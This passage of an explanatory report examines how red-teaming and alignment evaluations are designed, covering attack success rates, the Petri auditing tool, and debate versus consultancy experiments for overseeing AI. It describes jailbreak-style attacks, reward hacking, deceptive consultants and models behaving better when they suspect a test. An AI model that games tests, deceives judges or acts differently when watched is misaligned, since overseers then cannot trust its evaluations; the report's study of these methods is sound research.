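They also asked the smaller model to respond 50 times to each of 160 requests, without any special attack. At least one response counted as a success for 83% of the requests. Chu and colleagues had earlier reported 88% for the best of 17 attack methods on the same model, with about 50 attempts each. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but much of the attacks' apparent power may have come from the number of attempts.

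### Supposedly harmful prompts that were not harmful

The 160 requests came from Chu and colleagues, who wrote ten for each of 16 categories based on AI companies' usage policies. Without any attack, models complied with 31% to 52% of the requests overall, and with 80% or more in some categories. Rates this high could mean that the models were very unsafe or that many of the requests were harmless.

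Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten prompts about political activities against the OpenAI policy that was probably in force at the time. Complying with one prompt would clearly have broken the policy, seven were borderline, and two were clearly not violations. Many of the prompts asked whether the model *could* do something, such as generate campaign materials, without giving enough detail for it to do so. A model that answers "yes, tell me more" has not produced anything the policy forbids. Chu and colleagues had nevertheless cited the high success rate of attacks in this category as evidence that attacks could overcome OpenAI's ban on political activities.

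Harmless prompts in a red-teaming set can reverse a comparison because cautious models refuse more of them. Suppose 30% of the prompts are harmless. Model A answers all of these and complies with 5% of the harmful ones. Model B answers only half of the harmless prompts but complies with 10% of the harmful ones. The measured compliance rate across all prompts is 33.5% for A and 22% for B, so B appears safer even though it complies with harmful requests twice as often.

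Errors by the judge can have the same effect. If a model's true success rate is α, the expected measured rate is

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR is the share of failures it wrongly counts as successes. In an example by Chouldechova and colleagues, two models both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is right about 80% of each model's responses. One still gets a measured rate of 46% and the other 60%, because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on them. They also cite a study in which one judge put the success rate at 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while another put it at 64% and 36%.

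### One set of attacks or equal effort against each model

An evaluator can send one fixed set of attacks to every model, or spend the same effort developing attacks against each model separately. A fixed set is a crossed design. It measures how well models resist existing attacks, which is relevant to attackers who copy a prompt from the internet without adapting it. Tailored attacks measure how well a model resists someone willing to spend a certain amount of time or money attacking it.

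The main weakness of a fixed set is that someone had to develop it, often by testing it on a model. Suppose models A and B are equally hard to attack. A week's work on either one produces attacks that achieve 40% of the goals on that model, but many of them exploit its peculiarities and achieve only 15% on the other:

| Model used to develop the attacks | Success against A | Success against B |
|---|---|---|
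| A | 40% | 15% |
| B | 15% | 40% |
| Each model for its own attacks | 40% | 40% |

An evaluator might develop the attacks on A because A is free to download, then run them on both models and conclude that B is much safer. The 15% measures only how well attacks developed on A carry over to B. This is the same bias as in adversarial filtering.

Publishing the set of attacks can reverse the bias. If A's developer trains the model to resist every attack in the set, A's rate may fall to nearly zero while B's stays at 15%, even if another week of red-teaming A would still achieve 40% of the goals. Chouldechova and colleagues give a similar example, in which a developer trains a new version of a system on the benchmark used to test it. So giving both models the same test is not enough for a valid comparison.

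Comparing models doesn't always require using the same prompts. For example, testing a system for toxic speech in Canada requires different prompts in English and French, though the definition of toxic speech must be the same. Similarly, when attacks are tailored to each model, the prompts differ, but the goals, the success criterion and the attackers' resources should be the same.

It is hard to attack two models with equal resources. A hundred attempts by someone who has studied a model for months are more effective than a hundred by a newcomer, and red-teamers also differ in skill. If attackers stop after their first success on one model but continue on another, their successes are also counted differently.

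The choice between these designs can affect the results. *False Floors* (2026) tested five models and found that an attacker succeeded about 10 percentage points more often when it could choose a different attack for each model than when it had to use the same one on all of them.

*Inoculation Adapters* (2026) uses a compromise. An automated auditor probed four trained versions of a model. The researchers pooled the 50 prompts that produced the most worrying behaviour in each version, then ran every version on the whole pool. This restores the crossed design and stops any one version from supplying all the attacks. The original, untrained model was also run on the pool but contributed no prompts, so it probably had a small advantage.

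### How Petri audits a model

Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic launched in October 2025, uses one AI model (the auditor) to red-team another (the target). The person running it chooses both models and a judge. Each audit begins with a seed instruction, a short description of what the auditor should test. In an example from Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts*, the auditor plays a user at the start of a manic episode and tries to get the target to support the user's reckless plans.

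The auditor plans the scenario, writes the target's background instructions, invents any software tools the scenario needs and sends the first message. It reads each reply before choosing its next message, for up to 30 turns by default. If the target resists, the auditor can return to an earlier point and try another approach. The abandoned attempt stays in the auditor's record but is removed from the target's. At the end, the judge scores the transcript from 1 to 10 on dimensions such as flattery or dangerous behaviour. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* lists 38 built-in dimensions and more than 170 seeds, and users can add their own.

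Two targets given the same seed in Petri will have different conversations. The option to go back to an earlier point in the conversation also affects the number of attempts, because a target that refuses may face several more while one that complies immediately faces none. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) switched this option off to simplify measurement, removed 32 of the 181 seeds then available, and drew 50 of the rest at random for its main experiments. Such choices are reasonable, but scores from two studies that both used Petri may come from quite different tests.

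### What Petri's developers say about comparisons

For the first release, Anthropic tested 14 models with 111 seeds. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest overall score for misaligned behaviour, slightly below GPT-5. Anthropic called the evaluation "very provisional" because 111 scenarios leave many situations untested and current models are imperfect auditors. It added that Sonnet 4.5's tendency to speculate about whether it was being tested made precise comparisons harder, since a model that suspects a test may behave better than usual.

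Version 2, described in Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), added 70 seeds, rewrote older ones to be more realistic, and introduced a filter that makes the auditor revise implausible messages. Together, the rewritten seeds and the filter reduced signs of test awareness in Claude models by a median of 47%. Two auditors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, each ran all 181 seeds on every target, and three judges scored the 362 transcripts for each target. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did best, with similar results.

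Anthropic cautions that the scores are mainly meaningful relative to each other. Their absolute values depend on how many seeds could provoke a given behaviour, a number Anthropic calls "largely arbitrary". But the mix of seeds, like any choice of prompts, can affect relative scores too.

How the seeds were developed may also bias the comparison. Anthropic advises seed writers to try drafts on a few models, sometimes including older ones such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet that misbehave more readily. Keeping the seeds that work on an older Claude model could put newer Claude models at a disadvantage if they share its weaknesses. Using a Claude model as an auditor might instead favor Claude models, as with the self-bias of models that write questions. Neither effect seems to have been measured.

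Anthropic has since handed Petri to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that people will see its results as neutral. Independence from AI companies is valuable, but someone still has to choose the auditor and the seeds. Version 3 of Petri can test a model with the instructions and software it has in real use.

### How much the auditor and the seeds matter

No published study seems to have used Petri to rank a large group of models separately with different auditors or sets of seeds. *Petri 2.0* reports scores averaged over two auditors, so they don't show whether both auditors produced the same ranking. Smaller tests suggest, however, that the choice of auditor can matter a great deal.

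Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, used two auditors to test two targets for reward hacking, which here meant using unintended workarounds to complete impossible coding tasks. They also varied the material the auditor could consult. Each average below comes from 20 audits, except the last DeepSeek score, which comes from 18. Higher scores mean more reward hacking:

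| Auditor | Extra material for the auditor | Grok 4.5 as target | DeepSeek V4 Flash as target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | None | 4.8 | 3.9 |
| Grok 4.5 | A real codebase | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | A real codebase | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Records of the target's earlier tests | 6.1 | 4.8 |

With Grok as the auditor, adding a codebase reversed the order of the two targets. Chance could explain the reversal, since the 95% interval for DeepSeek's 3.9 (2.8 to 4.9) included Grok's score. Chance is much less likely to explain the large changes within each column. If someone compared Grok's 4.8 from one study with DeepSeek's 1.8 from another, most of the gap would come from the difference in the auditor's material.

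The records of earlier tests came with a short summary of the benchmark that had produced them. When Slater and colleagues gave the auditor only this summary, most of the increase in scores remained, so a few sentences were enough to change the scores substantially. The records made no clear difference with another set of seeds for the same behaviour. The researchers recommend trying several auditors before starting a full study.

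An auditor's safeguards can also affect which prompts a target receives. In the tests of whether targets follow harmful instructions, GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards blocked it from auditing unless it had the codebase, so Slater and colleagues had to exclude its results from that analysis.

More realistic material doesn't always lower the scores. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave a Petri auditor real codebases, tools and system instructions. A judge then mistook the audit for the real conversation in 32.8% of paired comparisons, up from 4.6%. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of reward hacking, however, didn't change significantly. They tested a different target with a different auditor, which may explain why their result differs from Slater and colleagues'.

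Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *When No Benchmark Exists*, estimated how much each role contributes to the variation in scores. They used their own tool, SimpleAudit, with eight Norwegian scenarios and models of several sizes, including versions with their refusals removed. The effect sizes were 0.52 for the target, 0.28 for the auditor and 0.25 for the judge. (These are partial η² values, which compare each factor only with the unexplained variation, so they needn't add up to 1.)

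Gautam and colleagues argue that differences between judges largely cancel when an evaluator compares two targets, because a strict judge is strict with both. Differences between auditors don't cancel in the same way, because a weak auditor puts too little pressure on the targets to expose their faults, while a very strong one makes even the safe models fail. When GPT-5 was the auditor, the differences between the safe models almost disappeared. They therefore recommend an auditor whose ability suits the targets.

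Petri 2.0 passed the same checks on its general measure of concerning behaviour, and the auditor and judge had only small effects on the scores. This is reassuring, but the test included models with their refusals removed, which are easy to tell from ordinary ones, so it is weak evidence that Petri can distinguish between two well-behaved models with similar scores.

Gautam and colleagues kept the scenarios fixed in these tests, so they could not estimate the effect of choosing different ones. Their comparison of two models for the Norwegian public sector gives some idea of that effect. Across 36 scenarios, the largest version of Borealis scored 6 points higher than Gemma 3 of the same size and had fewer critical failures. On the language scenarios alone, however, its critical failure rate was 3.8 percentage points higher than Gemma's. A set with more language scenarios would have reduced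 Borealis's advantage in critical failures and might have reversed it.

*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that writes its own scenarios from a description of a behaviour, and uses it to rank four Claude models by how strongly they favour themselves when acting as judges. Agreement between the rankings (Kendall's *W*) was 0.66 across different numbers of examples given to the tool, 0.63 across different conversation lengths, and 0.38 across different amounts of reasoning by the auditing model. With only four models, chance could easily produce an agreement of 0.38. Sonnet 4.5 was the least biased in nearly every test, but the order of the other three changed.

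The model that writes the scenarios also affects their content. When Gupta and colleagues asked models for questions to test political bias, GPT-5 wrote mostly neutral ones, while Grok 4's leaned towards the Democrats more than any other model's. A target that is biased only on questions with a political slant would look less biased if GPT-5 wrote the questions.

### When the aim is to find failures

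One reply to these criticisms is that red-teaming often isn't meant to rank models. A developer who wants to know whether a model can be talked into helping with a crime needs only one convincing example, whether or not other models faced the same prompt. Chouldechova and colleagues accept this and limit their argument to cases where people compare attack success rates. Anthropic likewise says that individual examples of bad behaviour are informative whatever the summary scores show. Gupta and colleagues recommend Petri for exploring a model's behaviour and Bloom for measuring how often a known behaviour occurs.

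The reply is right about finding failures, and it explains why a strong, adaptive auditor can be excellent at finding them but poor for comparing models. But the same exercises often produce rankings. Anthropic's first Petri release described Sonnet 4.5 as the lowest-risk frontier model, and readers will use published scores to choose between models.

Failing to find bad behaviour is much weaker evidence than finding it. If 100 independent attempts all fail, the chance of success per attempt could be as high as 3%, since an attack with that chance would fail 100 times in a row about 5% of the time. After ten failed attempts, it could be as high as 26%. A model with no known bad behaviour may be safer than other models, or red-teamers may have spent less time on it.

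## Debate experiments: how the choice of questions affects the verdict

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI models debate a question before a less informed judge, as a way to supervise systems that know more than their supervisors. The method assumes that lying is harder than exposing a lie, so the debater with the true answer should usually win.

Most debate experiments compare two ways of reaching a verdict, not two models. The usual baseline is consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge questions it. Experimenters measure how often judges reach the correct answer under each method. A set of questions can favour one method, just as it can favour one model.

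Questions enter a debate experiment at three points. The experimenter first picks the question set, including the wrong answer that one side will defend. The experimenter then assigns each model a side or lets it choose, which determines how often a consultant argues for the wrong answer. Finally, the judge may ask follow-up questions, and the replies become part of the evidence.

### A hidden story

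In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) asked questions about science-fiction stories that the debaters could read and the judges could not. They took the questions from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset, and kept only hard ones. Most people who had 45 seconds with the story had answered these questions wrongly, everyone with unlimited time had answered them correctly, and the answers depended on more than a sentence or two. Each question's wrong option was the one that earlier readers had most often picked as the best distractor.

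These rules stopped judges from relying on general knowledge or settling a question with one quotation. In 91% of debates, the judge began between 45% and 55% confident in either answer. When people argued, many of them from New York University's debate team, judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies (p = 0.04). When GPT-4 argued, judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies.

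The evidence for human debate is a little weaker than it appears from the p-value. The researchers added consultancy about four months after they began collecting debates, so the two methods had somewhat different participants. The test also treated all sessions as independent, although some shared a story or even a question.

### Nine tasks with the same models

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the result held for other kinds of questions, using language models as judges and 128 questions from each of nine tasks. Three tasks were extractive, with an article hidden from the judge, as in QuALITY. Five were closed, with no hidden text, and covered subjects such as mathematics and logic. One was multimodal, with text and images that the judge could also see. The wrong option was usually picked at random from the wrong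 answers to the original multiple-choice question, so it may have been easier to reject than the most plausible wrong answer.

Debate beat consultancy on every task when the researchers assigned the consultant's side. Whether it also beat a judge who answered alone depended on the type of task. On extractive tasks, debate helped every judge except the weakest, though letting the judge read the article worked better. On closed tasks, debate helped GPT-3.5 (p = 0.037), made no significant difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro, and lowered the accuracy of the weakest and strongest judges. On the multimodal task, it made no significant difference.

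### Disputed claims about COVID-19

People often have an opinion before they hear any arguments. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) therefore used 121 claims about COVID-19 and recruited 34 judges with mainstream views and 34 sceptics. Judges said whether a claim was true, took part in a debate or a consultancy, and answered again. They could ask questions in both.

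Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. Debate's final lead over consultancy was about 15 points among mainstream judges and 5 among sceptics, though the latter was not statistically significant.

GPT-4o helped select the claims and then argued both sides of them. One of its selection criteria was that an incorrect version of the claim should sound plausible, which presumably made the false side easier to defend. This probably made judging harder under both methods, but it is unclear which method it hurt more.

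### How much the type of question explains

Two other experiments with human judges help separate the effect of the questions from that of other factors. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, 2024) again used hard QuALITY questions, but had GPT-4-Turbo generate 16 versions of each argument and kept the most persuasive. Carro, Mester and colleagues (*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, 2026) hid no text. They wrote 100 questions about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life, and had Claude Opus 4.5 argue.

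| Experiment | Questions | Who argued | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | Hidden story | People | 84% | 74% |
| Michael and colleagues | Hidden story | GPT-4 | 78% | 80% |
| Khan and colleagues | Hidden story | GPT-4-Turbo | 88% | 78% |
| Rahman and colleagues | COVID-19 claims | GPT-4o | 70% | 60% |
| Carro and colleagues | Little-known science | Claude Opus 4.5 | 58% | 49% |

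Debate leads by about 10 points in four of the five rows, on three very different kinds of question, and the exception used the same kind of question as the row above it. The type of question therefore seems to explain little of the disagreement about whether debate beats consultancy. The debaters' skill may explain more. GPT-4 was so bad at defending false answers that judges did better with a dishonest GPT-4 consultant (87%) than an honest one (74%). Chance may also have contributed, because the sample was small enough (87 debates and 76 consultancies) that the result is just about compatible with a true 10-point lead for debate.

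The last row is weaker evidence than it looks. Carro and colleagues report that debate raised accuracy significantly, from 41.3% to 57.6%, but the starting figure was below chance. Each condition had roughly 100 participants, so the standard error is about 5 percentage points for each final figure and about 7 for the gap between the methods.

The type of question matters more when debate is compared with a judge answering alone. Kenton and colleagues provide the best evidence because they used the same models throughout. Part of this effect is built into the design, since a judge who can't read the story needs someone to quote it. Khan and colleagues' human judges scored 60% without help, which left plenty of room for improvement. But arguments don't always help when the text is hidden. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), an earlier paper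 that also used QuALITY questions, found that judges were most accurate when they saw no arguments.

Results can also differ between models on the same questions. On Carro and colleagues' questions, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall was not quite statistically significant. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested three pairs of models on one set of programming problems. Debate helped one pair and made no difference to the other two. It also helped both pairs tested on logic puzzles. The pairs that benefited had a critic that was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and a judge that checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. With only five pairs tested, this explanation is plausible but not established.

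The choice of baseline also affects the verdict. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), judges who read a separate case for each answer, with no rebuttals, did nearly as well as judges of full debates. Elasky and colleagues also found that removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference. Much of debate's lead over consultancy may therefore come from letting judges hear both sides, since in ordinary consultancy they hear only one.

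### Assigning the wrong answer half the time

In standard consultancy, the consultant defends the wrong answer in half of the sessions. Michael and colleagues intended this as a worst case, and it gives judges the same even odds as a debate, in which one side is always wrong. But a judge who trusts the consultant completely will score only 50%, however knowledgeable the model is.

Rahman and colleagues' data show how much depends on this choice. Their breakdown of the sessions implies that judges were right about 84% of the time when the consultant defended the correct answer and 37% when it defended the wrong one. If *s* is the share of sessions with a correct consultant, the accuracy of consultancy is

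0.37 + 0.47*s*

With *s* near one half, this gives the reported 60%. It matches debate's 70% when *s* is about 0.70. If the consultant were right more often than that, consultancy would come out ahead, provided judges responded to it in the same way.

Kenton and colleagues studied open consultancy, in which the model chooses which side to argue. They asked the consultant model each question directly and kept only the sessions in which its assigned side matched its own answer. The model answered 88% of extractive questions correctly, 84% of closed ones and 71% of multimodal ones. A judge who always agreed with the model would get the same scores.

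The researchers reanalyzed the existing sessions after dropping those in which the consultant argued against its own answer. Debate's accuracy stayed the same, because every debate already contains both answers, but its lead over consultancy disappeared or reversed. Consultancy now beat debate on extractive tasks. On the other tasks, the two were about level for the strongest judge, while weaker judges did better with consultancy.

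Chosen sides are appropriate for estimating how accurate verdicts will be when people consult a model that usually tries to answer correctly, while assigned sides are better if the main question is whether judges can resist a model that is wrong or deceptive. Assigned sides also provide more evidence about whether judges notice errors. With chosen sides, a model that is wrong on 12% of 200 questions gives only 24 sessions for measuring this, and the standard error of the judges' success rate could be 10 points. If sides were assigned so that half of the sessions had wrong answers, it would be 5.

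Kenton and colleagues found that judges were worse at rejecting a wrong answer when the consultant had chosen it than when it had been assigned. They suggest that the questions a model gets wrong are harder than average. Assigning right and wrong answers equally often therefore exaggerates how often a model is wrong but may understate how hard its mistakes are to catch. For the same reason, the 70% threshold above probably favors consultancy too much. When the model's own choice was wrong, judges rejected it far more often in debates than in consultancies, which matters a great deal if the verdicts will be used to train the model.

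In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) fixed the share of correct answers from the model at three quarters. Each of 192 participants discussed four hard questions with a language model, which had answered exactly three of them correctly beforehand. Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. They scored 73%, compared with 69% for the others, and the researchers found no significant overall benefit. The arguments did help when the model's original answer was wrong, but it was wrong on only one question in four. With equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the same help would have counted for twice as much. Participants scored 71% overall, less than the 75% they would have scored by accepting the model's original answers.

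Elasky and colleagues let one model propose an answer and the other decide whether to disagree, so judges are tested on mistakes that models really make. They scored judges with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to performance on correct and incorrect proposals, so a judge can't score well by always agreeing with the proposal. Debate raised this score by 7 to 16 points for the three pairs that benefited.

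### How an answer steers the next question

A judge's follow-up questions depend on the previous answers, so a consultant can influence what the judge asks next. It might answer a question about a suspicious passage with a reassuring quotation and a remark that draws attention elsewhere. In Michael and colleagues' human consultancies, the judge had failed to get key evidence from a dishonest consultant in 52% of the mistaken verdicts. In a debate, the opponent can supply that evidence without being asked.

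Good questions can still help participants find the correct answer. Recchia and colleagues read 72 conversations in which the participant reached the correct answer although the model had originally been wrong. In 40, the participant had drawn out contradictions or pieced together the answer from several replies. In another 20, the model supported the correct answer this time, by chance or because of how the participant had phrased the question.

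*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) proposes a way to keep the model from controlling the whole line of questioning. In the paper's example, a model claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts. Before the conversation, the organiser lists every requirement the schedule must meet, such as a speaker's two sessions not overlapping. In each round, with a fixed probability λ, the organiser picks a random requirement from the list and checks it against the original records. In the remaining rounds, the organiser can follow up on anything suspicious.

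If the schedule has a conflict, it violates at least one of the *J* requirements. Suppose the organiser carries out a check correctly with probability *c*. A round then exposes the conflict with a probability of at least *c*λ/*J*, whatever the model has said before. The chance that a faulty schedule survives *n* rounds is at most

(1 − *c*λ/*J*)<sup>*n*</sup>

With ten requirements and *c* = 0.9, the organiser needs 32 rounds to bring this below 5% if every check is random, and 66 if half are. Questions that only ask for clarification can suggest what to check later but don't count as evidence themselves.

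Zhang and colleagues calculate that the guarantee would require more than 300 successful checks for a list of 100 requirements. It also requires a complete list of things to check, which a question about a character's motives in a story doesn't have. The researchers have not tested the method with people, and their simulations with language models did not use the random checks. A debate experiment could still borrow the basic idea by asking every consultant a few questions, fixed in advance, before the judge starts to improvise.

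### Who asks the questions

No debate experiment seems to have been designed to measure how much the verdict varies with who asks the questions, the way survey researchers measure the effect of interviewers. The closest is Khan and colleagues' test with human judges. In one version of consultancy, GPT-4-Turbo questioned the consultant and a human judge read the transcript and decided. In the other, the human judge also asked the questions. Debate significantly beat both versions. The researchers also ran debates with and without questions from the human judge, and accuracy was identical. They found this surprising, because questions let judges direct a debate towards whatever they are unsure about.

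Elasky and colleagues found no significant effect of judges' questions in preliminary runs with one model. These results suggest that questions add little on average, but questioners could still differ widely. Michael and colleagues' two best judges were right in all 36 human debates they judged, and nobody knows whether they asked better questions, read the arguments more carefully or had easier cases. To find out, researchers could have several people question the same consultant about the same answer, then show all the transcripts to a separate group of judges.

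### What to report about the questions

Researchers running a debate experiment should report how many candidate questions they started with, who or what removed the others, and where the wrong answers came from. They should also report the judges' accuracy without help, because a method can't improve accuracy much when judges already know the answers. Michael and colleagues estimated from debaters' ratings that ambiguous or faulty questions limited the achievable accuracy to about 92.5%.

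For consultancy, the most useful figures are the judges' accuracy when the consultant argues for the correct answer, their accuracy when it argues for a wrong one, and how often the model would have chosen the correct answer itself. Readers can then estimate the judges' overall accuracy if the consultant argued for wrong answers more or less often. The second figure should preferably come from wrong answers the model would have chosen itself.

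A debate study should report the number of separate questions and topics alongside the number of verdicts. Rahman and colleagues' 896 sessions covered 121 claims about one disease, and Carro and colleagues' 507 participants judged questions from ten topics. Adding judges would not make up for so few topics. If judges asked questions, the study should include the transcripts and state whether judges could ask under both methods. Kenton and colleagues, for instance, let judges question consultants but not debaters, so their two methods differed in whether judges could ask questions as well as in how many models argued.

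## Choosing and assigning prompts so that no single evaluator decides the result

Whoever picks the prompts can favour one model without meaning to. The seven steps below spread that influence among several people and leave a record that others can check. They draw on survey research and recent evaluations because official guidance is still limited. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, whose draft was open for comment until March 2026, describes consistent practices as only beginning to emerge.

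### Step 1: write down the target population

Before anyone sees a response, the evaluator should write down who would ask the prompts, what topics and languages they would cover, and how much each kind of prompt counts. Anyone who sets the weights after learning which model does well on which topic is also choosing the winner, even if they are trying to be fair.

A description of which prompts to include is too vague if two people who use it separately to sort candidates into "in" and "out" don't mostly agree. Changing the description after the first results is also a bad sign, although some changes are legitimate. Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026), in *Clash of Languages*, tested how 11 models write about political topics in 16 languages. They dropped two topics from an earlier version, trust and political orientation, because their measure required a clear case for and against,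 and neither topic has one. They disclosed the change and based every reported number on the remaining 14 topics.

### Step 2: recruit several authors who don't know the models

The prompt authors should work separately and not know which models the evaluator is comparing. Landy and colleagues took a similar precaution in the study described earlier. They didn't tell their teams which result the original researchers had found, so the teams couldn't write materials to confirm it.

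People who know the expected result can bias the test materials they write, even if they never meet a participant. Strickland and Suben (2012), in *Experimenter Philosophy*, gave each student experimenter one of two hypotheses about how people ascribe mental states to groups, and asked them to write test sentences. Online participants then rated how natural the sentences sounded, and the ratings tended to favour whichever hypothesis the writer had received. Someone who expects model A to win at coding could easily bias coding prompts in the same way. Prompt writers also shouldn't try out drafts on the models being compared, since they may keep the prompts that one model fails.

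Because of the design effect, adding prompt authors is better than asking each one for more prompts. Choosing authors who resemble the intended users also helps.

The evaluator can check this step by asking the prompt writers afterwards to guess which models were compared, and by recalculating the result without each writer's prompts in turn. If removing one writer's prompts changes which model leads, either that writer has too much influence or the models are practically tied.

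### Step 3: stratify by topic and draw at random

Prompt writers should write more prompts than the comparison needs. The evaluator then sorts the prompts into topics, called strata, and draws a set number at random from each. Several people should write prompts for every topic, as in interpenetrating samples, so that an odd result on one topic can't be due to one writer.

Amayuelas and colleagues built 125 possible prompts for each side of each topic by combining standard phrases, and drew ten at random each time. Random selection mattered because differences between passages by the same model, in the same language and on the same topic, made up 88% of the variation. Someone who picked ten prompts by hand could have changed the result substantially without changing the topic.

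Stratifying improves precision less than one might expect. In the first section's worked example, model A wins 70% of coding prompts and 40% of everyday ones. If coding makes up 30% of the population, 100 prompts drawn without strata give a standard error of 5.0 percentage points, and fixing the number of coding prompts at 30 lowers it to 4.8. More importantly, stratifying ensures that rare topics get enough prompts and prevents anyone from favouring a model by choosing prompts within a topic.

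The draw has failed if the topic shares in the final set differ from the plan, or if someone later replaced a prompt because it looked odd. Faulty prompts should be removed before the draw, under a written rule.

### Step 4: give every model every prompt

When every model receives every prompt, differences in prompt difficulty cancel out. Amayuelas and colleagues tested every model in every language on every topic, but they seem to have drawn the ten prompts separately for each model, so two models could receive different prompts on the same topic. This probably matters little for averages over thousands of passages, but it adds avoidable noise when comparing two models on one topic.

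The models must also stay the same throughout the test. In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026), the program checked that the model identifier returned with each response matched the expected one, and stopped if it didn't.

Missing responses are the main warning sign, especially if one model has more of them than the others. Amayuelas and colleagues found 790 refusals among about 74,000 passages and repeated their analysis in two ways. The first dropped only the refusing model's results for the language and topic where it refused, which keeps more data but leaves the models with different sets of prompts. The second dropped that language and topic for all 11 models, which restores the crossed design but changes the target population by removing the most sensitive subjects. Their main finding held without the refusals. If users would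 also see the refusal, it is usually better to count it as a response and let the judge score it.

### Step 5: decide how conversations continue

When conversations have several turns, the evaluator can send both models the same follow-ups or have a person or simulated user respond to each model's replies.

Giving every model the same follow-up messages keeps the design crossed. *Audio MultiChallenge* (2025), a test of spoken conversation, gives every model the same conversation history, including the assistant's earlier replies, and scores only the last response. The alternative is to send prerecorded messages after each model's own replies, but then a small difference in the first reply can make the next message meaningless. HUMAINE, which sent every message to both models, has a similar drawback.

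The advantage of live conversations is that real users react to what the model says. In a scripted conversation, a model that asks a useful question gets no answer, and one that makes a mistake never has to respond to the user's complaint. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026), which replays users' messages from finished conversations, notes that its results leave out how users would have adapted to different replies.

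A borrowed history also affects the scores. In *Beyond Borrowed Histories*, Zhu, Du and colleagues (2026) took five long role-playing conversations and rewrote only the character's side, making one version better and one worse. Four models then continued each version. On a five-point scale, their average score was about 0.21 higher after the better history than after the original, and about 0.13 lower after the worse one. This doesn't show that a borrowed history changes rankings, because the models would stay in the same order if all their scores shifted equally.

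When conversations are allowed to run, one model may again get easier messages than another. *TurnFlow* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) limits this with a simulated user in three parts. A language model records what the tested model did, fixed rules determine how the user should react, and a language model writes the message. Replies with the same effect should therefore get the same reaction, whichever model wrote them. Simulated users may still be unrealistic. Zhu and colleagues asked a judge to tell real users' messages from those of a model instructed to play the user, and the judge mistook the model for the person only 18% of the time. For models trained on that person's own conversations, the figure was 56%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

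An older experiment compared the two approaches with human judges. Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, tested five ways of collecting judgments about BlenderBot, an early chatbot. In one, a person saw a reply from each of two models at every turn and picked the better one, which became part of a shared conversation. In another, judges compared two separate conversations, one with each model. In a third, people talked to one model and rated it at the end. (The other two were ratings of single replies and comparisons of chatbots talking to themselves.) The researchers expected the main version of BlenderBot to beat three variants, and calculated its win rates on three questions, such as which model sounded more human:

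| BlenderBot compared with | Shared conversation | Two separate conversations | One model rated at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A version allowed to give short replies | 74–84% | 77–85% | 58–65% |
| A much smaller version | 49–55% | 56–61% | 60–66% |
| A version not trained on dialogue | 85–93% | 54–70% | 70–73% |

The shared conversation was by far the best method for revealing the weakness of the version without dialogue training, whose replies often made little sense in context. Part of its advantage comes from the scoring, which counted each conversation as a win for the model that won more turns. When each turn was counted separately, the win rates were 75% to 84%, still higher than with the other methods. The differences in the middle row could be noise, because they are small and each figure for the shared method is based on only about 40 conversations.

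The results suggest that matched follow-ups are good at revealing replies that don't fit what came before, while separate conversations may be better at revealing differences that build up over many turns, such as repetition. This is more a reasonable hypothesis than an established rule, because the results cover only three pairs of models, all long out of date. The shared method also introduces a bias, because the model that wins more turns writes more of the history that both must continue. A fixed opening can also favour one model. Every conversation began with "Hi!", and the main version did very badly against the smaller one on the first turn, apparently because it returned the greeting less often.

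The choice should depend on the target population. Matched follow-ups suit a comparison of how models respond in a given situation, while free conversations suit a comparison of how users' conversations turn out. An evaluator can also use both. *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026) fixes the earlier replies in two of its six types of test and includes each model's own replies in the other four. With matched follow-ups, the evaluator should count how many stopped making sense for each model. With free conversations, the evaluator should check whether the user gave one model more information or more chances to correct itself.

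### Step 6: have someone else judge a share of the prompts

Prompt authors, like Arena's users, know what they wanted from an answer. But they may also prefer answers written in their own style, and, as with HUMAINE, these preferences are hard to separate from the choice of question. So the evaluator can give a random share of each author's prompts, say a quarter, to other judges who don't know which model wrote which answer.

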